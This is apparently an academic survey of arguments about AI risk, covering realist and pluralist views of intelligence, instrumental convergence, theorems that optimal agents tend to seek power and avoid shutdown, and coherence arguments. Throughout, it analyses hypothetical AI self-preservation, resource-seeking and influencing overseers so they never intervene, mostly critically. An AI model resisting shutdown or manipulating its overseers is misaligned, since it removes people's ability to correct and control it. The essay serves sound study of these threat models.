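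However, a system whose contents are fixed can still do harm. If it is already good at breaking into computers, it can do so on the day it is released. A coding agent can also keep notes in a file and use them later, even if the model inside it never changes.

### One scale or many?

Researchers disagree about whether intelligence is one thing. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard describe a spectrum between two views in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025). Realists think intelligence is a single, universal capacity, so we can compare a crow, a person and a chess program by how much of it they have. Pluralists think there are many capacities, each tied to a particular sort of agent and environment, with no common scale.

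A formula by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter shows what the realist view involves. The intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ w<sub>μ</sub> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

where V is how well the agent does in an environment μ, and w is the weight given to that environment. Adding up the weighted results for all environments gives one number. The formula makes sense only if success in one environment is comparable with success in another, which pluralists deny.

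Desert ants find their way home by tracking the distance and direction they have travelled. This works well in a featureless desert but would be disastrous in a forest. A realist can say that ants and people have different ways of solving the same problem, planning a path under uncertainty. A pluralist replies that "path planning" is not a natural kind, and that the observer has imposed one description on two different activities.

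Pluralism also has a problem, because if any way of coping with an environment counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word explains nothing. Oldenburg and colleagues suggest that pluralists would do better to study other properties, such as how dangerous a system is to other agents.

Oldenburg and colleagues say the realist and pluralist views lead to "categorically different assessments" of AI risk. Realists worry about superintelligent agents with goals that span many domains, look for general alignment methods, and tend to favour regulating systems by capability. Pluralists expect different threats in different settings, such as biased decisions in criminal justice or misinformation, and prefer rules for particular applications. They don't decide which view is right, and they note that many researchers take both sorts of risk seriously.

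This is a plausible description of how researchers tend to divide, but neither assessment follows from the view of intelligence alone. A universal scale could measure how well systems achieve the goals people set them without implying that they have goals of their own. And a pluralist can worry that one system will have several unrelated abilities, such as hacking and persuasion, that are dangerous together.

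### General intelligence as a property cluster

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, treats general intelligence as something between one capacity and an unconnected list of abilities. On this view, it is a property cluster, meaning a set of abilities and the mechanisms that keep them together. For example, when stress weakens a person's working memory, she may compensate by directing her attention more carefully or relying on what she already knows.

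Reynolds starts from a test by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that scores AI systems in ten areas, including reasoning, memory and speed, and gives each area 10% of the total. He proposes unequal weights, based partly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. In his example, reasoning gets 14% and processing speed 6%. He then adds three measures of stability, each ranging from 0 to 1.

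| Measure | How to test it | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Profile stability | Repeat the tests after a delay, with reworded questions or without the usual tools | The system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses |
| Durable learning | Teach the system something, then test it in fresh sessions one, three and seven days later | It retains what it learned |
| Error decay | Give it several attempts at a problem, with minimal feedback | Its errors fall, with few setbacks |

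Profile stability can hide a general decline, because the pattern stays the same if every score halves. Reynolds therefore also reports how far the average falls. He combines the three measures by multiplying them and taking the cube root, so a serious weakness in one is hard to make up for with the others. A system that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 gets about 0.55, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.67.

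An AI can belong to the cluster to a greater or lesser degree. For the highest of three illustrative tiers, Reynolds suggests a weighted ability score above 90%, a combined stability score above 0.9, and a score on each stability measure above a threshold based on human performance. A system gets credit for what it does with tools only if it performs reasonably well without them. In one of his hypothetical cases, a system's score for retrieving information falls from 80% to 65% when it loses its database, which is acceptable. In another, the score falls from 80% to 20% when the system loses the text it was consulting, which suggests that it never had the ability.

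The weights depend on an inference from people to machines, and whether such inferences are sound is part of the dispute. Reynolds calls the weights a starting point and proposes to revise them through experiments that weaken or strengthen one ability in an AI and measure the effect on others. He also predicts that systems with poor durable learning will get much worse at new reasoning problems after three days, compared with systems that retain what they learn. This seems doubtful for a model with fixed contents, because it is the same model on Thursday as on Monday and should reason equally well in a fresh session, even if it remembers nothing from Monday's lesson. Reynolds accepts that equal performance would show that his account is wrong about how learning and reasoning are related.

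### What the risk argument needs

The risk argument requires that some systems be good enough at the relevant tasks and have the goals and planning ability that would make those skills dangerous, but not that intelligence be one thing. Carlsmith's version already takes this form, and a system that scored zero on durable learning could still have the advanced capability his version requires. Reynolds himself says that narrow AI could have a huge economic impact without approaching general intelligence.

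If intelligence were one quantity, a system that was brilliant at biochemistry would probably be good at military strategy too. Without that assumption, the argument is harder to make, because its proponents have to show that the dangerous abilities occur together in the same system, or in systems that work together.

How capable an AI must be to escape human control also depends on the opposition it faces. The same hacking skill might be enough to take over a poorly defended network but useless against a well-defended one, so measuring the AI's abilities alone is not enough to determine whether people would lose control of it.

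## What must be true of a system for instrumental convergence to apply to it?

An AI able to overpower its operators would still need a reason to do so. Instrumental convergence is meant to supply that reason, whatever the AI's final goal. As Bostrom formulates it, attaining things like survival and resources "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

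That statement and Bostrom's arguments for it contain several conditions. The system must have a final goal that concerns the future, and must choose its actions by how well they serve that goal. It must be intelligent enough to notice that the means would help, which is partly why Bostrom concentrates on superintelligence. It must also be able to obtain the means without giving up too much. Bostrom grants that an agent may not gather resources if it lacks the technology to do so easily, and that a latecomer may find that its rivals already have them all.

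An agent with a modest goal can still have reason to keep using more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32. Each check is worth less than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the agent and it has no better use for them, it never has a reason to stop. Drexler proposes giving AI systems bounded tasks, which limit the time and resources they may use as well as what they should achieve. Limits on time and resources would rule out the endless checking.

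### A theorem about power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the thesis mathematically. It uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from numerical rewards. In this model, the world has a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to another state, sometimes partly by chance.

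A reward function gives every state a number, and these numbers represent the agent's goal. A discount rate, γ, between 0 and 1, represents the agent's patience. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. An agent behaves optimally if no other way of choosing actions would bring it a higher total of discounted rewards.

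Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power an agent has in some state, they work out the best total it could collect from there under each of many reward functions, and take the average. They make two corrections. They subtract the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence, and they rescale the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

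POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the highest total discounted reward the agent can get starting from s.

The theorem is about "most" reward functions, a word Turner and colleagues use in a special sense. Shuffling a reward function means assigning the same numbers to different states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its shuffled versions count for the claim as against it.

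Suppose an agent with unlimited patience must choose between going left and going right, and the long-run destinations on the right include a relabelled copy of those on the left, plus others. Turner and colleagues prove that going right is then optimal for most reward functions. Whenever a reward function favours the left, exchanging the rewards of the matching states produces one that favours the right, so at least as many reward functions favour the right as the left.

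This matters for shutdown because researchers usually model being switched off as a single state that the agent can never leave. In Pac-Man, for example, being caught by a ghost leads only to the "game over" screen, while a surviving agent can reach thousands of other states. Most ways of assigning rewards to these states make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's actual scoring.

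### A case small enough to calculate

Suppose an agent first moves either to "off", where it stays forever, or to "on". From "on" it must move to one of three states, A, B or C, and stay there forever. Each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so ties have probability zero.

A fully patient agent counts only the reward of the state it ends up in. It goes to "off" if "off" has a higher reward than A, B and C, and otherwise goes to "on". Each of these four permanent states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the agent chooses "on" with probability 3/4. An agent that counts only the reward of the next state compares the reward for "off" with the reward for "on" itself. Each is equally likely to be higher, so this agent chooses "on" with probability 1/2.

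For agents with γ between 0 and 1, the probability of choosing "on" depends on how rewards are distributed. If rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability is 1/2 + γ/4, or 62.5% when γ is 0.5.

In this example, a state's power doesn't depend on the agent's patience. With the same rewards between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and "on" has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. (The patient agent also chooses "on" with probability 3/4, but that is a coincidence.) An agent that looks only one step ahead has more power in "on" but still chooses "off" half the time, because the extra power gives it no reason to choose "on".

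Instead of drawing rewards at random, we can count the ways to assign a fixed set of them. The rewards 10, 5, 3 and 0 can be assigned to the four permanent states in 24 ways. Six of these give the 10 to "off". In the other 18, a patient agent prefers "on". The ratio is the same for any four different numbers.

Counting arrangements doesn't require knowing how likely each one is, but inferring "this agent will probably stay on" from "18 of the 24 arrangements favour staying on" assumes that they are about equally likely. Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice.

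### Does the agent have to be optimal?

Turner and colleagues' theorem covers only agents that behave optimally, which no trained system does in a complicated environment. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. If every setting that leads to "off" has three distinct variants that lead to "on", then at least three times as many settings lead to "on" as to "off".

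This condition is easy to meet. Even a procedure that goes to one of the four permanent states at random meets it trivially, because it stays on three times in four whatever its settings. A procedure that always goes to "off" doesn't meet it, because no change of settings makes it stay on.

A system also needs some competence to be retargetable. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an algorithm called DQN never learns to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards for distant treasure can get it to go elsewhere. A later algorithm, Go-Explore, explores much better, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be far more retargetable. They suggest that agents in 2022 didn't resist shutdown because they couldn't learn the complicated sequences of actions required, and that better training methods will remove this obstacle. That was a reasonable guess at the time, but the paper doesn't test it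 on any trained agent outside a game.

### Systems that don't choose outputs for their effects

All these results concern decisions that depend on their consequences. Suppose somebody connects a spelling checker to a power switch, so that the computer shuts down whenever the checker outputs "off". Given the sentence "She turned of the light", the checker outputs "off" and the computer shuts down. If the switch instead started three more copies of the program, the checker would still make the same correction. Its output depends on the sentence, so counting the states the computer could reach afterwards doesn't help to predict it.

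The same seems to be true of AlphaFold, judging by its training. It could be described as an agent rewarded for accuracy, but that reward depends on the output itself, not on what people do with it afterwards. There are no end states whose rewards we could shuffle to make AlphaFold return a different protein shape.

Turner and Tadepalli draw a related distinction between retargeting over actions and retargeting over outcomes. In the opening scene of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player can take five actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. Suppose the other four are fatal. If rewards are assigned to the actions themselves, at least four times as many reward settings favour some other action as favour the ladder, so most of these agents die. If rewards are assigned to the places the player could reach later, most agents climb down and live. Whether the mathematics predicts that most agents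 survive therefore depends on what their preferences are about.

Training might still lead a system built as a predictor to choose outputs for their effects, in which case these results could apply to it. The theorem assumes a system that already selects outcomes, so it is not evidence that any particular system does.

### From useful means to catastrophic ones

Thorstad separates three claims that people tend to run together under the name of instrumental convergence:

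- **Goal Realization**: certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit**: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit**: they would be likely to pursue them to that catastrophic degree which, in Thorstad's view, Carlsmith's argument needs.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. So Goal Realization can be true of an agent when Goal Pursuit is not, at least for more drastic means. Most people who pursue money and influence have no interest in ruling the world.

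An agent's goals can also be somewhat wrong without being dangerous. Thorstad gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea, which is misaligned but has no obvious reason to overthrow anyone. For Catastrophic Goal Pursuit to hold, the system must either care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that it outweighs everything. Thorstad accepts that training often produces slightly wrong goals, but thinks nobody has shown that the errors will be this large.

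He mainly criticizes the theorem of Turner and colleagues. He points out that it concerns avoiding shutdown, which would explain why a system already trying to disempower humanity is hard to stop, but not why it would try. Turner and colleagues also suggest that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they present this as a conjecture.

Thorstad also considers replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the worked case, replacing "off" with ten such states would make a fully patient agent go to Dreamland with probability 10/13, or about 77%.

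If this is right, engineers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If it is wrong, that is probably because an intelligent agent would see that the states of Dreamland are much alike and value them about equally. But then we can't predict behaviour by counting states, which also undermines the argument that agents will avoid "off" because it is only one state.

This objection seems correct, though limited. The number of states on each side of a choice depends partly on how finely the modeler divides up the world. A defender can reply that the futures open to a running system differ in ways that real goals often concern, such as the number of paperclips, whereas the states of Dreamland don't. This reply is plausible, but it assumes something about which goals are realistic, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such an assumption.

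Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on shuffled versions of them. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of shuffles that favour a crime, but barely changes the chance that he will commit one.

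Whether instrumental convergence applies to an AI depends on which goals its training could easily have produced. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards in training would lead to different internal goals, so that training could produce many of the shuffled versions. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) consider only goals compatible with an agent's training, and argue that an agent with such a goal is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument, which Clark (2026) cites as support in *The Veto Variable*, narrows the gap that Thorstad identifies. But as Clark notes, they assume that training gives the agent some goal, and their argument is mathematical, not experimental.

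### What would randomly chosen desires favour?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about Sia, an imaginary superintelligence, if we knew only that she had desires and nothing about what they were. He treats her desires as a random draw. Every complete way the world could turn out gets a score for how much she desires it. The scores are independent of one another, and every outcome has the same expected score.

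In a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is staying alive and the other is dying. She might want to die, or want what would happen after her death. Gallow therefore finds no general tendency towards survival, gathering resources, acquiring better technology or improving her own mind.

He does find three other tendencies. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, because a gamble's value is an average over many outcomes and averages are rarely extreme. A certain outcome therefore has a better chance of being the best option. If the outcomes' scores follow a normal distribution, the spread in an action's expected value is proportional to the square root of the sum of its outcomes' squared probabilities. That square root is 1 for a certain outcome and 1/2 for an even gamble among four.

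In many decisions where Sia could change her desires, she is also more likely than not to keep them. Suppose that changing them would make her choose prize *a*, while keeping them would leave her free to choose *a* or *b*. She then compares one outcome with the better of two others. If the three outcomes' scores come from the same continuous distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues against a stronger claim, that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

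Finally, Sia tends to prefer actions that leave her more choices later. Gallow's reasoning gives the same answer as the worked case, since "on" leaves three outcomes to choose from and "off" leaves one. But he denies that preferring more choices means preferring to survive. For example, Sia might have to choose between a safe option, which ends the game, and Russian roulette, which kills her one time in six. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to many possible later choices and the safe option leads to none, so, other things being equal, Sia is more likely to play.

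The advantages in Gallow's results are also small. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to pick either. If Sia chooses among four actions, she has at least a 12.5% chance of choosing each one, even if it looks to us like a poor means to her ends.

Even when something would be useful to an agent, the agent may have no good reason to pursue it. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but isn't trying to become one, because it would take a long time and he would probably fail. People sometimes reply that these drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that something is a drawback for an agent only if the agent doesn't want it, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires. He is right about drawbacks like boredom or lost leisure, but less clearly right about others, such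 as time. An agent that can do a job in a minute gives up less of whatever else it wanted to do than one that needs a year.

The assumption that Sia's scores are independent is also very strong. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like one with a million and one. Agents with real goals give similar scores to similar outcomes, which could make the tendencies stronger or weaker depending on what the goals are about. Gallow's result is best read as showing how little follows from complete ignorance of an agent's goals.

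What it means for an action to "promote" a goal is also disputed. Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of promotion, and that existing accounts, whether in terms of probability or of fit, don't support the dangerous kind of convergence.

### When is power worth having for almost any goal?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. Like Gallow, he considers an agent that has random goals and maximises expected utility. He drops the assumption that the agent's scores for different outcomes are independent, but assumes that we have no reason to expect any outcome to score higher than another, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all of them.

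Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each final outcome. If one option makes available every lottery that another does and more, the random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and would accept at least a small risk to get it.

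Survival roughly fits this description. An agent that stays on can usually get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing, and it can also do other things. Tarsney therefore finds some support for survival as a convergent goal, where Gallow finds none. The difference comes largely from how they describe outcomes. For Tarsney, the same outcome can come about whether the agent is dead or idle, while Gallow allows Sia to care whether it is dead or idle. An agent whose only goal is that paperclips exist fits Tarsney's description better, and one that cares strongly about whether it exists fits Gallow's. We would have to study a given AI to find out which description is more realistic for it.

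Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so one option rarely includes everything another offers. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict what random agents will tend to choose. For example, suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, leaving the rest at 1/12 each.

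An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the option that rules the disaster out, because the other leaves a 1/12 chance of it. An agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the option that gives that outcome a 1/4 chance instead of 1/9. Without some idea of which sort of agent we have, we can't say which option gives it more useful power.

The problem mostly disappears when power is absolute or nearly so. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no agent that maximises expected utility would prefer another position. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining that much power, unless their other prospects are already very good or the drawbacks of trying are too great. It is less predictive for agents in a world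 like the present one, where nobody can hope for absolute power and seeking it carries serious risks.

An agent can also gain power in this sense without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict starts when they want different things and stop deferring, and Tarsney leaves open how often an AI's gain in power would be a loss for humanity.

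### Replies from people who worry about AI

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who think that AI poses a serious risk to humanity, accept that some traditional convergence arguments may fail if we know nothing about an AI's goals. They suggest assuming more about its circumstances instead. For example, people might constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better ones, take what they produce, and frustrate most of their goals. An AI that wanted to survive would then have more reason to do something drastic.

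They also say that critics are asking for too much, because their argument only needs convergence to lower the probability that AI systems will share human values by a few percentage points. Tarsney similarly argues that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be plenty to worry about. This is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the risk because convergence isn't certain. But evidence is still needed, because a probability calculated for an agent with random goals may not hold for an agent that people have trained.

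Clark tries to avoid random goals altogether. Switching a system off early sets back any goal that requires it to keep running, as with Omohundro's chess robot. So, other things being equal, an agent that treats its goal as settled benefits if people become less likely to switch it off. This could be true even of an AI that really values human welfare. It would have no reason to kill the people who can override it, but it might have a reason to influence them so that they never do.

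For the agent's goal to count as "settled" in this argument, the agent must regard an override as containing no useful information, either about what its goal should be or about mistakes it is making. An agent unsure of its goal could prefer to let people correct it. The argument also assumes that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes and maximises expected utility. Coherence arguments are supposed to show that capable agents must be like this, because they would otherwise expose themselves to sure losses. Tarsney makes the same assumption for his own proofs but is sceptical of these arguments. Clark also concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough for a prediction.

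Clark's argument is the most useful of these for judging a particular system, because it replaces a claim about all possible goals with conditions that a system either meets or doesn't.

### A checklist

The questions below combine Bostrom's conditions with others from the later debate. If the answer to any question from "Effects" to "Price" is no, the system has no instrumental reason to seek survival or resources, or a much weaker one. The answer to "Other concerns" affects whether the system would act on such a reason, and the answer to "Scale" affects whether the result would be a catastrophe.

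| Condition | Question to ask about the system | A case where the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | If the system knew that an output would have a different effect, could that change which output it chooses? | The spelling checker wired to a power switch |
| Final goal | Is there some result it keeps aiming at in new situations? | A program that picks a destination at random |
| Future | Does its goal depend on what happens after the moment when people might switch it off? | An agent that counts only the next state |
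| Own role | Would the goal do worse without this system, or without another that shares its goal? | A system whose replacement would do the same job equally well |
| Understanding | Does its model of the world include the switch, the people and the resources? | AlphaGo, whose model covers only the board |
| Price | Can it get the means for less than they are worth to it? | A robot that must fetch milk as soon as possible, and would only be delayed by hoarding resources |
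| Other concerns | Would it go ahead despite everything else it values, including people's ability to correct it? | Thorstad and the bank |
| Scale | Would it seek enough power, at people's expense, to leave them permanently without control? | The deferential friends ordering pizza |

Most of these conditions come in degrees, and whether a system meets them can depend on the job. An agent might have no use for its own survival while renaming a file, but some use for it during a month-long project. The result can also differ between a model and the larger system that contains it. A model that forgets everything between requests may have no lasting goal, while the software around it keeps a list of unfinished tasks and restarts it every morning. It therefore makes sense to apply the checklist to the whole system, on the longest job that people give it.

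## Does greater capability make a system goal-directed?

Instrumental convergence applies only to systems with a final goal, which AlphaFold probably lacks and GPT-3 may lack. This limit would matter much less if every system started to pursue goals once it became capable enough. An argument about idealised agents would then eventually apply to whatever systems people build.

There are two main arguments that greater capability makes a system goal-directed. According to coherence arguments, a capable system will avoid sure losses, and an agent that avoids sure losses must act as if it is maximising expected utility. According to the argument from long tasks, a system can't reliably finish long, difficult jobs unless it behaves as though it wants something. If either argument is sound, capable systems will be goal-directed, meaning we can predict what they do in new situations by asking what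 would achieve a certain goal.

### The money pump

Suppose a bet pays £10 if a fair coin lands heads and costs £4 if it lands tails. On average it brings in £3. Expected utility works the same way, but with utilities in place of pounds and the agent's own confidence in place of the coin's chances:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) U(s<sub>a</sub>)

Here Cr(s) is how confident the agent is that the world is in state s, and U(s<sub>a</sub>) is how much it wants the outcome of taking action a in that state.

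In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if it were maximising expected utility.

| Condition | What it requires | Someone who violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | A person who can't rank two careers but wouldn't call them equally good |
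| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | A person who prefers bananas to apples, carrots to bananas and apples to carrots |
| Continuity | If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other is worse | A person who would give up A to avoid any risk of C, however small |
| Independence | If it prefers A to B, it prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, whatever it gets otherwise | A person who prefers tea to coffee, but would rather toss a coin for coffee or cake than for tea or cake |

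These conditions are enough to turn preferences into numbers. Suppose an agent prefers going to Rome over going to Oslo, and going to Oslo over staying at home. If we assign Rome a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0, Oslo's utility is the chance of Rome at which the agent is indifferent between a certain trip to Oslo and a gamble between Rome and home. If that chance is 70%, Oslo has a utility of 0.7, and a coin toss between Oslo and Rome has an expected utility of 0.85.

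A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent with a guaranteed loss. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2023) describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It now has the apple it started with and is three pence poorer. If its preferences stay the same, it will repeat the trades, and after 33 rounds it will have spent 99p.

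The coherence argument is that developers will work hard to make advanced AI competent, that a competent system won't lose money like this, and that it will therefore meet all four conditions. If so, it will act as if maximising expected utility. Many people also think such a maximiser would be dangerous if its utility function were even slightly wrong.

### Preferences with gaps

The argument needs a money pump for each condition, and Bales points out that nobody has found one for continuity. Someone who violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a risk of 1%, 0.1%, or any smaller amount. That may be odd, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because each payment reduces the risk a little.

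It isn't obvious that an advanced AI would avoid this pattern. Bales imagines a system that cares about wellbeing and treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. A fraudster might demand £100 from it to prevent such suffering. But the system would have to consider whether there was a better way to spend the £100 on preventing infinite suffering, and there probably would be.

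Completeness is more controversial. SJ Beard, who studies existential risk, borrows Derek Parfit's idea that some goods are only roughly comparable. A woman might prefer being a good writer to being a bad one, and a good lawyer to a bad one, but have no preference between being a good writer and a good lawyer. This differs from indifference. If she were indifferent, an extra £500 for writing would make her prefer it, but she might still have no preference.

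A gap like this seems to make her exploitable. Suppose she has a writing job with a £500 bonus. Somebody offers her a legal job in exchange, and she might accept because she has no preference between the two. If he then offers her the writing job back without the bonus, she might accept that too, and she would have lost £500.

Beard proposes that she give up her current career only for one she strictly prefers. She then refuses the legal job, and the pump never starts. Every exchange she accepts is an improvement, so she can't end up worse off unless her strict preferences run in a circle. She could also take the legal job, remember what she gave up for it, and refuse any later offer worse than that. Neither policy requires her to decide whether writing is better than law.

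A defender of coherence can reply that her policy amounts to a utility function, since she acts as if she were maximising something. Beard answers that almost any behaviour fits that description. The argument was supposed to show that she must have a single ranking of outcomes, and she still doesn't have one. She stays in whichever career she starts in, writing or law.

Philosophers haven't settled whether greater capability makes a system goal-directed. Elliott Thornley has argued that there is no successful money pump against incomplete preferences in AI systems. Bales suspects there is one, at least if the aim is to model a system's behavior rather than how it makes decisions. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a preference. Bales defines preferences by what an agent would choose, so someone who has to pick one of two careers would count as having a preference about them.

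### Would a capable system close every gap?

Even if there were a money pump for every condition, a capable system might not need to protect itself against them all. Companies compete fiercely, but many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each director could be consistent, but the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Boards still vote, so either the risk of exploitation is small or voting has advantages that outweigh it.

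Bales gives reasons to think that an advanced AI would be in a similar position. A money pump works only if somebody knows the system's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right things to trade. Satisfying the four conditions also doesn't protect a system from the ways people usually exploit one another, such as lying or making threats. A developer worried about an AI losing money might do better to teach it about the stock market.

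Maximising expected utility exactly is also computationally intractable if the agent distinguishes enough possible states of the world, so a real system has to approximate it. And a system with circular preferences might prefer not to remove the circle when designing its successor. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and could build a successor that prefers A to C. The successor would sometimes pay to get A instead of C. That would be worse than wasting the money according to the designer's preferences, which rank C above A.

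Bales concludes that pressure to be competent will push AI systems towards behaving like expected-utility maximisers, especially in the situations they encounter most often, but may not make them behave that way completely. This seems right, though it leaves open what the systems would maximise.

### The robot that always twitches

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI researcher Rohin Shah argues that we can describe anything at all as maximising expected utility. Take a robot that does nothing but twitch. Let h be everything that has happened to it so far and a be an action it could take next, and define its utility function as follows:

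U(h, a) = 1 if the robot would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The robot gets 1 at every step, and any other behaviour would get less, so it maximises this function. The same method works for an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with A. It even works for the fruit trader, if we say that the trader likes a banana best at one o'clock, a carrot best at two and an apple best at three, and is happy to pay a penny each time.

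Whether the theorem is informative therefore depends on how we describe outcomes. If an outcome is an entire history of the world, including everything the agent did, the conditions rule out no behaviour. They do rule out some behaviour if an outcome is only a snapshot, such as which fruit the agent is holding. But Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's preferences are about snapshots, and neither the theorem nor the money pumps give one.

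A function like the robot's also fails the test for goal-directedness. We can write it down only if we already know what the robot would do in every situation, so it can't help us predict anything new. But someone who knows only that a chess program is trying to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen in a position nobody has seen before.

Shah thinks a twitching robot could be intelligent. It might contain a very accurate model of the future, including the effects of each possible action, that has no influence on its movements. He agrees that nobody would build such a robot, but that is because of what people want from machines. His point is that intelligence alone doesn't imply goals.

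The worry about slightly wrong utility functions has a similar gap. Suppose a utility function assigns 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and mistakenly assigns 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe. Nothing terrible follows from that small error. The worry makes more sense for mistakes about broad matters, such as whether people care that their experiences are real. But a utility function defined in terms of such matters already describes an agent with goals, so in the dangerous case the argument assumes the goal-directedness it was supposed to prove.

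Unlike the coherence argument, Omohundro's argument starts with a system that has goals and concludes that it will come to maximise a utility function. That could be true even though we can't infer from a utility function that a system has goals. Shah does concede that he would expect a system with a utility function written explicitly inside it to be goal-directed most of the time, because the function would have to be fairly simple.

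### A better use for coherence

The coherence view is much stronger as a claim about systems that people already use to get results. Imagine an AI that manages a health budget to save lives. It spends £100,000 on a treatment that saves one person, although the same money would save ten people in another ward. Its developers can see that it is saving fewer lives than it could, and they will prefer a version that moves the money. If they keep making corrections like this, the system will come to value a life at roughly the same amount in every ward. We could then predict its decisions about a new ward from its decisions about the old ones.

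Competence and consistency are connected in this example, but the connection depends on the developers having chosen a goal and trained the system to serve it. The consistency may not extend beyond the health budget, and nothing in the example implies that the system has any view about its own power supply.

Such consistency can be very narrow, as in a chess program that considers only legal moves. A utility function can also include limits on how an agent behaves. For example, an agent could copy a profit-maximising trader whenever the trader's next move is legal, and make no trade when it isn't. This agent would perfectly maximise a utility function while obeying the law.

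Training that agent might be hard. Profits come in every day, while a court may take years to decide that a trade was illegal, so the agent would get much less feedback about legality than about money. Rules about actions may also have loopholes. But these are practical problems about which utility functions are easy to train, and the theorem doesn't cover them. Bales suggests looking for answers in how developers currently train AI, or in a possible bias towards simple functions.

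### Long tasks and wanting

The argument from long tasks starts from the work we want AI to do. Some people had said that language models turned out not to want much, and that anyone who had expected agents should admit it. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and that not wanting much and being bad at long tasks were more or less the same fact.

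Soares uses "wanting" to mean a pattern of behaviour in which a system brings about an outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might start to, whatever was going on inside it, if it spat out an orange, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

Long tasks require goal-directed behaviour because unexpected things happen along the way. Suppose a biologist asks an AI for a complete plan for a series of six experiments, each with ten possible results. To cover every sequence of results, the plan would need a million branches, and the AI would have to work out in advance what the results in each one meant. It is far easier to run an experiment, think about what happened and choose the next. But if the AI's target changes after every surprise, it will never finish, so it has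 to keep returning to the same one.

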